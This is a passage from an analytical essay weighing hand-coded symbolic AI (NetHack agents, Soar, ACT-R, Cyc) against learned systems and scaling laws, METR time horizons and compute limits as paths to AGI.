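The 2021 NetHack Challenge is a more recent case and much harder to dismiss. NetHack is a text-based computer game from 1987. The player explores a dungeon of about fifty levels, different in every game, to fetch an amulet and bring it back. Death is permanent, and a winning game can take hundreds of thousands of steps. The organisers set up separate tracks for neural and symbolic programs to encourage a contest between them. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) reports that symbolic programs took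 the top three places overall.

The winner, AutoAscend, was a collection of hand-written strategies that could interrupt one another. It stopped exploring to fight when a monster appeared, and stopped fighting when it needed emergency healing. In combat, it used a formula to score each of 34 possible actions and took the one with the best score. Its rules for food were to eat safe, fresh corpses until full, to eat rations when hungry, and to pray when fainting, but not more than once in 500 turns.

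AutoAscend's median score of 5,300 was nearly three times that of the best entry in the neural track. That entry, from the team RAPH, was a hybrid in which hand-written rules decided what to do and a neural network handled the fighting. In *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2023) report a larger gap, with the symbolic median more than four times the neural one, probably because they left hybrids out.

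Hambro and colleagues think symbolic programs won because programmers could write down a plan, such as finding a particular town. Learning such plans is very hard when useful rewards are rare and come long after the actions that earned them. But a score of 5,300 is only just above a beginner's. Human games that end in victory average nearly 7 million points, and no entry came close to winning.

Most of the learned entries used little computing power. A baseline that one team shared with the others trained in under a day on one gaming graphics card, so a defender of Sutton could say that nobody had tried scale yet. Piterbarg and colleagues then tried some scaling. They recorded a large set of games played by the winning program, trained networks to imitate it, and added reinforcement learning. Their best agent improved on earlier fully neural ones by 127% without practice in the game itself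 and by 25% with it, but they found that scaling alone didn't close the gap.

### LLM agents in NetHack

Unlike the 2021 networks, LLMs have read guides to the game, but they still play it badly without help. In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models either the game's basic commands or a library of 78 hand-written skills, such as exploring a level or fighting at close range. They scored progress as a percentage, based on how deep a player gets and how experienced the character becomes. The average was 0.69% with basic commands and 1.98% with skills, and the cost of a game fell by 86%. GPT-5, the strongest model in the test, reached the fourth level in 3% of games without the skills and 84% with them.

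The skills also helped the models learn. Cupiał and colleagues trained two small models by reinforcement learning and found that those using skills gained about seven times as many dungeon levels as those using basic commands. Sutton's third premise predicts the opposite in the long run, but the training lasted only 264 updates, so the result mostly confirms that knowledge helps at the beginning. The library had gaps, though. In one game GPT-5 had to drop its gold to satisfy a guard, found no skill for it, and went back to basic commands.

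The best agents have gone much further. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar scale, which estimates the chance that a human at the same point would go on to win. It gives 20.6% as the highest published result for a single game, GPT-6 Astra's best of five. With the paper's own harness, which logs everything that happens and lets the model search the log with code, GPT-5.6 reached 25.7% in its best first game. Over five linked games it reached 40.8%, but all five started from the same random seed, so knowledge of the dungeon could carry over. These are the best of many attempts. The average best result over five linked games was 24.5%, or 13.5% without the log.

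No direct match has settled whether these agents now play better than AutoAscend. The nearest comparison comes from *Agent Plasticity* (Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026), which let models revise their own notes and Python tools between sets of ten games. Claude Opus 5.5's average score rose from about 2,000 to about 6,000 over forty rounds. Other models improved little, and GPT-5.6 Sol got worse. AutoAscend, the hand-written program from 2021, may well still be ahead of Opus 5.5 on score, even though its median was 5,300. A few very good games raise a median much less than an average. AutoAscend also had to play every type of character, while Opus 5.5 always played a Valkyrie, one of the easiest, and had an expert's guide to the game. One in twenty of AutoAscend's Valkyries scored over 30,000.

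### Where the human effort went

Within a week, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that machine learning moves human ingenuity elsewhere rather than removing it. People design the convolutional network, choose the training procedure, and put their knowledge into the labels on millions of images. Even so, one network mistook a stop sign with some tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign, an error no human driver would make, because people know that stop signs are red.

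Some of this is out of date. The Vision Transformer works without most of the convolutional design, and LLMs train mostly on text that nobody labelled for the purpose. Brooks is right that people still do a lot of the work, but designing a network for pictures in general isn't hand-coding under the working definition.

His objection about chips and energy use is harder to answer. He wrote that progress on individual chips was slowing, and that the computers in a self-driving car used about 2,500 watts while a human brain uses 20. Sutton's first premise holds only if computation keeps getting cheaper. Developers have kept increasing the computation they use partly by buying far more chips, but their budgets can't grow exponentially forever. If the growth in computation stopped before AGI arrived, hand-coded knowledge would regain some of its value, as it did for KataGo.

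The choice of examples also favors learning. Chess, ImageNet and CASP all have clear scores, which make it easy to train a system and to tell who won. Hand-coding has its own successes, but people rarely call them AI or hold contests for them. Income tax software, for example, is hand-coded, and replacing it with a neural network would be foolish because the rules are already written down and an occasional error is unacceptable. A list of famous AI contests therefore leaves out most of the problems that hand-coding solved.

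### Counting the winners

Even with these biases, a simple count is useful. For each task, the table classifies the system that led when the newer approach broke through and the system that leads now.

| Task | Hand-written part that remained | At the breakthrough | Now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Tree search | Hybrid | Hybrid |
| Go | Tree search | Hybrid | Hybrid |
| Speech recognition | Pronouncing dictionary, later dropped | Hybrid | Mainly learned |
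| Image recognition | Convolution, later optional | Mainly learned | Mainly learned |
| Translation | Corrections for length and omissions | Mainly learned | Mainly learned |
| Protein structure | Database look-up, geometric constraints | Mainly learned | Mainly learned |
| NetHack | Nearly everything | Mainly hand-coded | Unclear |

Learning has won six times out of seven, or 86%, if every winner with an important learned part counts as a win for learning. With so few cases, a less confident estimate is sensible. Laplace's rule of succession adds one imaginary case to each outcome, which gives (6 + 1) / (7 + 2), or 78%.

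Counting hybrids separately changes the result a good deal. With the present classes, and NetHack still counted as hand-coded, four of the seven winners are mainly learned (57%), two are hybrids (29%) and one is hand-coded (14%). At the time of the breakthroughs, three were mainly learned, three were hybrids and one was hand-coded. If AlphaFold 2 also counts as a hybrid because of its database look-up and geometry, only two of the seven breakthroughs were mainly learned. Adding Deep Blue and the expert systems as separate contests would raise the hand-coded share from one in seven to three in nine.

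So the evidence that learning will be an important part of the winner is strong, but the evidence that the winner will be mainly learned depends heavily on how one classifies a few systems. The seven cases also aren't independent, because DeepMind was responsible for three of the breakthroughs and nearly all of the seven drew on the same advances in deep learning.

The trend supports Sutton's view more than the count does. Developers have dropped the hand-written chess formula, the pronouncing dictionary and much of AlphaFold's special geometry. Tree search has survived, but it includes no human judgement about which chess positions are good, and Sutton always counted search as a general method. Some mixtures keep more hand-coded knowledge. For example, Dr. Fill, the program that came top of the 2021 American Crossword Puzzle Tournament, combined deep learning with classical AI and knowledge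 specific to crosswords.

### Earlier methods that looked final

Jensen, Danks and colleagues (2025), in *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research*, point out that deep learning is only the latest approach to dominate AI. Symbolic processing, knowledge-based systems and statistical machine learning each seemed to open a new age before being replaced. They think a dominant approach looks final because its early supporters advertise its strengths, researchers are busy exploiting it, and its successor is usually obvious only in hindsight.

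Their history gives another rough base rate. Three approaches came and went between 1956 and about 2010, so each lasted about 18 years on average. If the chance of replacement is 1 in 18 every year, the chance of a replacement within the next ten years is 1 − (17/18)¹⁰, or about 44%. Three cases are too few to support a precise figure, and this one is not a forecast. Predictions about timing can also be badly wrong. AI100 suggested in 2021 that deep learning's recent dominance might be coming to an end, but deep learning has since become far more dominant.

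The pattern is evidence against assuming that today's methods will last until AGI. It is much weaker evidence for a return to hand-coding, because the last two changes, to statistical methods and then to deep learning, both increased the share of the work done by learning. Of the six futures that Jensen and colleagues describe, only neurosymbolic AI is defined by bringing back explicit symbols. The others, such as robots that learn from physical experience or computers built more like brains, could still be learned systems.

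### From narrow tasks to AGI

An AGI would need to handle speech, images and language, and learned systems now lead in all three. People hand-coding an AGI could use learned systems for these abilities, as in the previous section's example of a rule base with a neural speech front end. They would still have to write down the knowledge and reasoning behind thousands of kinds of work. Teams of experts managed this for one game or one branch of medicine at a time, and every new task required more writing. The record is therefore stronger evidence against a mainly hand-coded AGI than the learned systems' six wins out of seven would suggest.

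This record is much weaker evidence that scaling will be enough. AlphaZero could play millions of games in a perfect simulation where every game had a definite result, and the image and translation systems learned from huge collections of correct answers. Someone starting an unfamiliar office job has neither. NetHack is closer to that situation because it requires long plans and rewards are rare, and learned systems have done worst there. Hand-written skills still help LLMs play it, but Claude Opus 5.5 tripled its score using notes and tools it wrote for itself, which count as learned.

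## Building general intelligence by hand

Hand-coded programs have lost most of their contests with learned ones, but this doesn't rule out hand-coded AGI. The main theoretical reason to think hand-coding could produce AGI is the physical symbol system hypothesis, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon put forward in their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, published in 1976. The hypothesis is that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action".

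A symbol, in their sense, is a physical pattern, such as a string of bits in a computer's memory. Symbols combine into expressions, and the system has processes that create, change, copy and destroy expressions. An expression designates an object if the system can use the expression to affect the object or to make its own behaviour depend on the object. An expression can also designate a process, which the system can then carry out. In the kitchen speaker, "town: Leeds" designates a place and "look up forecast" designates a procedure.

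Newell and Simon used "sufficient" to mean that people could organise any large enough symbol system to show general intelligence. They used "necessary" to mean that anything with general intelligence, including a person, will turn out on analysis to be a symbol system. They treated both as empirical claims and accepted that the hypothesis could be false.

Newell and Simon noted that their definition comes very close to describing any general-purpose computer, so the claim of sufficiency amounts to saying only that some program would be intelligent. It doesn't follow that people could write that program. A practical plan also needs the required knowledge to be finite and possible to state, and a way to draw conclusions from it quickly.

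### One cycle of a production system

Many symbolic programs reason with productions, which are if-then rules. A production system compares its rules with a working memory, a short list of what is currently true and what the program is trying to do. Suppose the kitchen speaker's working memory contains:

- goal: give a forecast
- day: tomorrow
- town: unknown
- home town on file: Leeds

Its long-term memory contains these rules:

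1. If the goal is a forecast and the town is unknown, ask for the town.
2. If the goal is a forecast, the town is unknown and there is a home town on file, use the home town.
3. If the goal is a forecast and the town and day are known, look up the forecast.

The program first finds the rules whose conditions match, which are rules 1 and 2. A common policy for choosing between them is to take the rule with the most conditions, because it fits the situation more closely. The program therefore fires rule 2, which changes "town: unknown" to "town: Leeds". The cycle starts again, and now only rule 3 matches.

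Laird, Newell and Paul Rosenbloom first built Soar in 1982, according to *Evaluation of Cognitive Architectures for Cyber-Physical Production Systems* (2019). Soar separates suggesting an action from taking it. *Score* (2023) explains that its rules can add information and suggest operators, but only an operator can change what is already in working memory. In this example, some rules would propose "ask" and "use the home town", and others would say which is better. If no rule decides between them, Soar reaches an impasse and creates a subgoal of choosing. It might simulate both options and find that using the home town produces a forecast without asking anybody.

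Soar then writes a new rule that prefers the home town in such cases, so the same impasse won't occur again. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) describes this as "effectively updating its source code". This is real learning, but it mostly saves the program from repeating a deduction that its existing rules already allowed. Later versions of Soar added reinforcement learning and separate memories for facts and past events.

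ACT-R, which the psychologist John Anderson developed, adds numbers that control how easily the program recalls each fact. *A Novel Skill Modeling Approach* (2025) calls this the subsymbolic level, beneath the symbols and rules. In the basic formula, if the program used a fact at times t₁, t₂ and so on before the present, then

activation = ln(t₁^−0.5 + t₂^−0.5 + …)

If time is measured in days, a fact used both one day ago and four days ago has an activation of ln(1 + 0.5), or 0.41. A fact used only once, sixteen days ago, has an activation of ln(0.25), or −1.39. With the usual settings, ACT-R recalls the first fact six times as fast. The formula imitates human forgetting, which fits ACT-R's purpose. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022) says ACT-R's main goal is to model human behaviour, while Soar's is to build general agents.

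Neither architecture comes with much knowledge. In Engadget's *The evolution of cognitive architecture will deliver human-like AI*, Rosenbloom compared an architecture to a programming language, because somebody still has to program or teach the system that runs on it. *Representational Issues in the Debate on the Standard Model of the Mind* (2018) similarly criticizes Soar because its agents start without general knowledge.

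### Cyc

Doug Lenat started Cyc to supply that knowledge. The expert systems of the early 1980s were brittle. They worked well on problems their builders had foreseen but failed badly on others, usually without detecting that anything was wrong. In a favourite example of Lenat's, someone describes a rusty car to a medical program, which diagnoses measles from the reddish spots. A programmer can add a rule that cars don't catch measles, but the program will still make the same mistake with a rusty bicycle.

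People cope with surprises by falling back on more general knowledge, or on an analogy from a distant subject. A doctor might think of an infection as an invading army and try to contain it. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) argued that a program with broad enough knowledge could do the same. They planned to encode a one-volume encyclopedia of about 30,000 articles, most one paragraph long, together with the common sense its writers took for granted. They estimated that this would take 150 person-years, with each person encoding a paragraph a day.

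They also expected the work to get easier. A new entry could be an edited copy of a similar old one, and the number of new common-sense concepts needed for each article would fall from dozens to about 0.1.

Cyc reached conclusions by combining its logical statements, an approach that Wolfram (2023) remarks in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* would have been familiar to Aristotle and Leibniz. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) give the example of working out whether a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. Cyc has rules that a daughter is one's child, that people love their children, that a first step is a big achievement, that people are happy when someone they love achieves something, and that happy people smile. It assumes that the person is not smiling and combines the rules until it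 reaches a contradiction, after about half a dozen steps. Those steps also serve as its explanation for concluding that the person is smiling.

The rules are only usually true, so the result is a strong argument rather than a proof. This matters more as the argument gets longer. Lenat and Marcus say that Cyc often produced arguments a hundred steps long. If each step had a 99% chance of holding, independently of the others, the whole chain would have only about a 37% chance of holding (0.99¹⁰⁰).

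Lenat's team ended up hand-coding Cyc's inference as well as its knowledge, because a general method of inference proved too slow. Cyc's general theorem prover timed out on more than a million queries in a row, and the team eventually switched it off. By 2023, Cyc relied on over 1,100 specialised reasoners. One of them works out in advance everything that contains a given place, so Cyc can look up whether Austin is in the Milky Way. Another balances chemical equations. When Cyc was too slow at a new job, the team asked human experts what shortcuts they used, and often wrote another reasoner.

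According to Stanford Magazine, a consortium of American technology companies, including Motorola, Kodak and Hewlett-Packard, paid for the project's first ten years. In 1994 the project became a separate company, Cycorp, which relied on contracts with businesses and the government. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a system that helped the Cleveland Clinic find patients for clinical studies. It also describes work for financial firms to detect possible insider dealing. These applications are useful, but conventional expert systems could do similar jobs.

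In *Cyc*, Yuxi Liu estimates that the project took 2,000 person-years and $200 million over forty years to produce 30 million rules, and concludes that it failed. Liu says there is still no evidence that Cyc has general intelligence, and that Cycorp's secrecy made the problem worse. Liu's verdict seems fair for Cyc as a route to AGI, though the secrecy also makes it hard to say exactly how much Cyc could do.

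### The knowledge-acquisition bottleneck

The slowest part of building such a program, known as the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck, is getting knowledge out of people's heads and into a form the program can use. Typing is a small part of this work. When Lenat and colleagues tried to enter an encyclopedia's statement that grebes, a kind of water bird, have small wings, they found six things it could mean, such as that the wings were short in centimetres, short for a water bird, or short compared with the rest of the grebe. The intended meaning was that a grebe's wings are small for its body by the standards of water birds.

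Much of what Cyc needed was also too obvious for anyone to have written down. Lenat (1995) notes, for example, that people can usually see each other's noses but not their hearts, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, while half a table isn't a table. Cyc's staff looked for such facts by asking what the writer of a text assumed readers already knew. In "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", a reader knows that the head is the horse's because horses have heads and barns don't, so someone had to enter those facts into Cyc.

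Cyc's own figures give a rough idea of how long this would take for an AGI:

30 million assertions / 2,000 person-years = 15,000 assertions per person-year

*CYC*, a progress report from the mid-1990s, reports about a million assertions from a person-century of work, or 10,000 per person-year. This average over the whole project is only one and a half times the early rate. The two totals may not count quite the same things, but they are not evidence that the work became dramatically easier as Cyc grew.

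Nobody knows how many assertions an AGI would need. Suppose there are 1,000 occupations, and each takes 100,000 assertions, about twice the number of patterns that Simon thought a chess master could recognise. Suppose common sense takes another 100 million, or over three times Cyc's total. Then:

200 million assertions / 15,000 per person-year = about 13,300 person-years

Cyc's team of about 50 would need 267 years. At Cyc's average cost of $100,000 per person-year, the work would cost $1.3 billion, which a large technology company could easily afford. A thousand people could finish in about 13 years if they worked as efficiently as Cyc's staff. But Lenat and Marcus report that larger teams generally got less done in total, because their work was less coherent and they had more layers of management. If 5% of the occupational knowledge went out of date each year, 333 people would have to work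 full-time to replace it.

The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. It also assumes that people can put all the necessary knowledge into words. Lenat and Marcus concede that even English may be unable to express what a cat looks like or how to use a can opener.

A more serious problem for Cyc is that learned systems did not need this work. Text contains many indirect traces of common sense, although Lenat thought it was missing from books because it was too obvious to print. Writers describe people spreading peanut butter and sitting at tables, and a model that learns to predict what they write learns much about both. The horse and barn sentence resembles the puzzles in the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test that researchers designed to require common sense. By 2019, a neural language model could solve about 90% of those puzzles.

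### The frame problem

A program that has all the facts about a situation still has to work out which of them remain true after something happens. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named this the frame problem in 1969. Suppose a robot moves a blue cup from a table to a shelf. The program can use a rule about moving objects to infer that the cup is now on the shelf, but in ordinary logic it can't infer that the cup is still blue or that the door is still shut without more rules. With 100 possible actions and 1,000 properties, programmers might need nearly 100,000 extra rules about what doesn't change.

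One solution is to assume that everything stays the same unless a rule changes it. In 1987, Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott showed that this can go wrong. In their example, someone loads a gun, waits for a while, and shoots at a person. By default, the gun stays loaded until the shot and the person stays alive after it, but both can't be true. The logic gives no grounds for concluding that the person dies rather than that the gun unloads itself during the wait. Logicians later found ways round this, such as listing, for each property, every action that can change it. A production system mostly avoids the difficulty, because its working memory changes only when a rule changes it.

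Side effects are harder. Moving a cup also moves any spoon in it, and if the cup was holding down letters beside an open window, the letters may blow away. Somebody must have written the relevant rule, and the program must find it among tens of millions without checking them all. Lenat and Marcus suggest treating the probability that a fact is still true as declining over time, so that someone who owns a house today probably still owns it next year. But they add that events such as a divorce can interrupt the pattern, and a hand-coded system needs rules specifying which events affect which facts.

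### The surviving projects

The hand-coded tradition continues mainly in systems that also learn. OpenCog Hyperon, a project led by Ben Goertzel, combines a large shared store of symbolic knowledge with several methods of reasoning and learning. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023) claims that the design is broad enough to reach human-level AGI and beyond, and that LLMs, or systems centred on them, are too simple to do so. The paper bases its case for Hyperon on the design, not on a demonstration of anything like general ability. The plan relies on "autonomous learning and human education and supervision", and the design can include neural networks, so if it succeeds, the result would probably be a hybrid or a mainly learned system.

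Pei Wang's Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS) assumes that a reasoner never has enough knowledge or time. It attaches two numbers to each belief. If w is the amount of evidence and w⁺ is the part that supports the belief, then, with the usual setting,

frequency = w⁺ / w

confidence = w / (w + 1)

After seeing three white swans and one black one, NARS gives "swans are white" a frequency of 0.75 and a confidence of 0.8. After 30 white swans out of 40, the frequency is still 0.75, but the confidence rises to 0.98. People wrote its rules of inference, but many of its beliefs can come from experience. Demonstrations of NARS have mostly been small, such as simple robots that use a neural network to recognise objects.

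Researchers have used Soar for more substantial work. In the 1990s, a Soar program with over 5,000 hand-written rules flew simulated military aircraft. Later Soar agents controlled robots and learned tasks from spoken or written instructions. More recently, Laird and his colleagues have used LLMs to supply some of the task knowledge that people used to write.

In 2017, Laird, Rosenbloom and Christian Lebiere, who works on ACT-R, proposed a "standard model of the mind". It describes what their architectures have in common: perception, action, a working memory, separate long-term memories for facts and skills, and a cycle that chooses one action at a time. The model summarizes agreement among researchers and is not a program that can be run. Some people who build LLM agents have taken up its ideas. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* uses a similar arrangement of memories and decisions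 but gives an LLM much of the work that hand-written rules do in Soar. None of these hand-built projects has shown abilities nearly as broad as those of today's LLM agents.

### What the defenders say

Defenders of symbolic AI point out that it has had very little money. Cyc's $200 million comes to only $5 million a year. In a conversation with the software engineer Grady Booch in early 2023, Marcus complained that most funding was going to LLMs, and said that AI still lacked large databases of knowledge that machines could interpret. The budgets differ partly because machine learning has performed better. AlexNet beat its rivals in 2012 with two graphics cards, and the big investments came later. Cyc had ten years of steady funding before it had to bring in its own revenue.

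They also argue that the usual comparisons are unfair, because tests reward plausible answers and give no credit for a complete chain of reasoning that a user can check. This is a good argument for using symbolic systems where errors have serious consequences. It would be more persuasive as an argument about AGI if Cycorp had published competitive results on tests of common sense, which was supposed to be Cyc's strength.

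The most interesting reply is that intelligence depends on how the parts work together, so a system might show little general ability until all of them are in place. Rosenbloom told Engadget that intelligence won't simply emerge from the individual pieces and that researchers have to study the fixed structure that connects them. Laird suggested that evolution may have taken so long to produce intelligence because it had to find that structure. This could explain why cognitive architectures have looked unimpressive so far. But supporters could also use it to excuse any amount of failure, unless they say which combination of parts should produce the improvement. Booch, who had studied Soar, ACT-R and Sigma (a descendant of Soar), agreed that architecture was the unsolved problem but thought AGI was still a few generations away.

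The argument supports designing the structure by hand, but not writing the knowledge that way. Engineers could fill the same structure with neural networks, as builders of LLM agents already do. Lenat eventually proposed a combination. He and Marcus suggested that an LLM and Cyc could check each other's conclusions, and they expected any trustworthy general AI to need both approaches.

A mainly hand-coded AGI is possible in principle but very unlikely to come first, and a probability of about 1% seems reasonable. Learned systems would have to stall for decades while a much larger project than Cyc solved problems of coordination and inference that Cyc never solved. Its staff would also have to keep writing most of the knowledge themselves, because a system with mostly LLM-written knowledge would count as mainly learned under the working definition.

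## The argument that today's machine learning is enough

If nobody is likely to write an AGI by hand, perhaps the AI companies already have a method that will produce one and only need to use more of it. This is Amodei's view, and it depends on four premises:

1. A neural network's prediction error falls predictably as its developers add parameters, data and computation.
2. Lower error, combined with more reinforcement learning, produces general abilities.
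3. Developers can keep increasing the inputs for long enough.
4. AGI needs no ability that the method can't provide.

In this section, "today's machine learning" means text prediction followed by reinforcement learning, with a harness around the finished model. This definition would include a better way of cleaning the data but not LeCun's JEPA, and it leaves many possible changes in between unclassified.

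### Error and scale

An LLM gives a probability to every token that might come next in a text. Its loss on each token is −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that did come next. Researchers usually report the average loss over a large sample of text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in ten would have a loss of 2.3.

In 2022 DeepMind trained over 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted a simple formula to the results:

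L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The first fraction is the error from the model being too small, and the second is the error from having too little data. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. Much of it remains because text is partly unpredictable. For example, no reader can know whether a stranger's diary will go on to mention Tuesday or Wednesday.

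DeepMind's constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the training runs from the colours of the dots in a published chart, and found that the original constants fitted them badly. DeepMind's researchers confirmed that their fitting software had stopped too early. The corrected formula is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2,085.43 / D^0.3658

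These constants describe models from 2022 and are now out of date, but they show how the formula behaves. DeepMind used its results to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens.

| Model | Error from size | Error from data | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 0.082 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| Ten times the size and data | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.886 |
| A hundred times the size and data | 0.016 | 0.014 | 1.848 |

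Increasing both N and D tenfold cuts the size term to 45% of its previous value and the data term to 43%. Training computation is roughly proportional to N × D, so each row needs about a hundred times as much as the row above. The first hundredfold increase lowers the loss by 0.088, and the second by only 0.039. Chinchilla is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 7.2 equally likely options, and in the second row the number falls to 6.6.

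The shape of the curve is better established than its constants. *Chinchilla Scaling* estimates the floor at 1.82, but *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) fits the same formula to 217 of the smaller runs and gets a floor between 1.89 and 1.91. If the higher estimate is right, no model of any size could reach the loss of 1.886 in the second row.

More recent evidence comes from *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of the company's base models, which have been trained to predict text but haven't had any later training. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and is now below 0.8. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from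 2022 until early 2026, and has fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast.

Raschka (2026) concludes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that training on text still improves models, which seems right. But the formula doesn't predict a sudden acceleration. If developers multiplied N and D by the same factors every year, the loss would fall by a little less each time. So the apparent acceleration must come from faster growth in the inputs, a better method, or a measurement error. OpenAI mainly credits long-term research and investment in computation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI and computation, suspects a measurement artifact. If better research was the main cause, the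 data support the view that machine learning will produce AGI more than the view that scale alone will.

### From lower error to new abilities

We couldn't work out what future models would be able to do even if we knew their loss. The loss is an average over all tokens, and the tokens that matter most may be rare. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a long multiplication, and a new model gives the right answer a probability of 90%, up from 10% for the previous model. The loss on those tokens falls by ln(9), or about 2.2, but this lowers the average loss by only about 0.0002, too little to notice.

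Long tasks have a similar effect. If a job has 50 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes 8% of jobs. At 99% it finishes 61%, and at 99.9% it finishes 95%. Gradual improvement in per-step accuracy can therefore look like the sudden arrival of a new ability.

Pachocki accepts that nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI had given its models unsolved mathematics problems for over a year before it upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76, which began to produce one important result after another. Pachocki expects more new abilities when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be.

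The best-known measure of AI models' abilities comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests them. METR collects tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled people to do most of them while being timed. It then fits a curve to each model's success rate against the time a person needed. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve predicts that it will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that the horizon measures difficulty, and that the people METR pays know less about a task's background than someone who does that job every day. A two-hour horizon is therefore closer to what a new employee could do in two hours than to what an experienced one could.

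*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates: about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The last estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours, because Opus 4.6 could do some of the hardest tasks METR had. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

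ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, accounted for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks, and found that the doubling time of AI time horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could still be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes, while above 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. The tenfold jump from GPT-4 to o1 was mostly within the 2-to-30-minute range, so the later growth, from 40 minutes to many hours, is more impressive than it looks on METR's chart.

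Mowshowitz notes that the loss of OpenAI's base models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Over the same period, METR's time horizon rose roughly ninetyfold, from 4 minutes to about 6 hours. Better text prediction can't explain much of that increase, so most of it must have come from reinforcement learning, longer reasoning before each answer, and better harnesses.

Progress in mathematics has been even faster. When the research group Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores can no longer separate the best models.

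Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many such benchmarks into one scale, so that it can compare models that never took the same test. On Epoch's figures, GPT-4 scored about 126, GPT-5 scored 150 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Naam's rule of thumb, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's horizon at an 80% success rate. By that rule, 14 points a year would be nearly three doublings, or about a sevenfold increase.

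METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. The title of its November 2026 update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, fairly summarizes the result. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially.

So the recipe produces a wide range of abilities, and it is now hard to argue that it only produces better autocomplete. But better scores don't always make a model more useful. Mowshowitz, who reviews each major release, wrote in *AI #197* that GPT-6.2 Astra was more intelligent than its predecessors but worse in many practical ways, and he kept using Claude Opus 5.5 for most things. This is the impression of only one user, though an experienced one.

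### Money, power, chips and data

Epoch estimated in 2024 that the computation used to train leading models was growing more than fourfold a year. The computing power of the best chips grows by only about 35% a year, so most of the increase came from buying more chips and running them for longer. Tom's Hardware reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than in 2025. At that rate, they would spend $7.1 trillion in 2030, over a fifth of current US GDP. The growth in spending will have to slow, but somebody may build AGI before it does.

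Slower growth in computation would cause a long delay. If computation grows fourfold a year, the hundredfold increase between two rows of the Chinchilla table takes a little over three years. If budgets stopped growing and only the chips improved, it would take about fifteen years.

Electricity may limit growth before money does. The largest AI data centre operating in September 2026, xAI's Colossus 2, had a capacity of about 946 megawatts by Epoch's estimate, close to the output of a large nuclear reactor. In a 2024 study of physical limits, Epoch expected power to be the tightest limit, followed by the supply of chips, but still concluded that by 2030 a company could train a model with about 10,000 times the computation of GPT-4.

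The supply of text is another limit. Epoch put the stock of usable public text at about 300 trillion tokens and expected developers to use it up between 2026 and 2032. LeCun says a typical LLM already trains on 30 trillion, so one more tenfold increase would use all of it. Reinforcement learning partly avoids this problem because the model generates its own attempts, but someone still has to supply the tasks and a way to score the attempts.

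Reinforcement learning has also been unusually cheap to expand, because it started from a very small share of the computation. If it takes 1% of the total, a company can do ten times as much of it and pay only 9% more. Once it takes half, doing ten times as much makes the total bill 5.5 times as large. For this reason *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, predicted that growth in horizons, then about tenfold a year, would return to a slower rate in 2026 or 2027. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his series on AI and computation, Ord also expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+".

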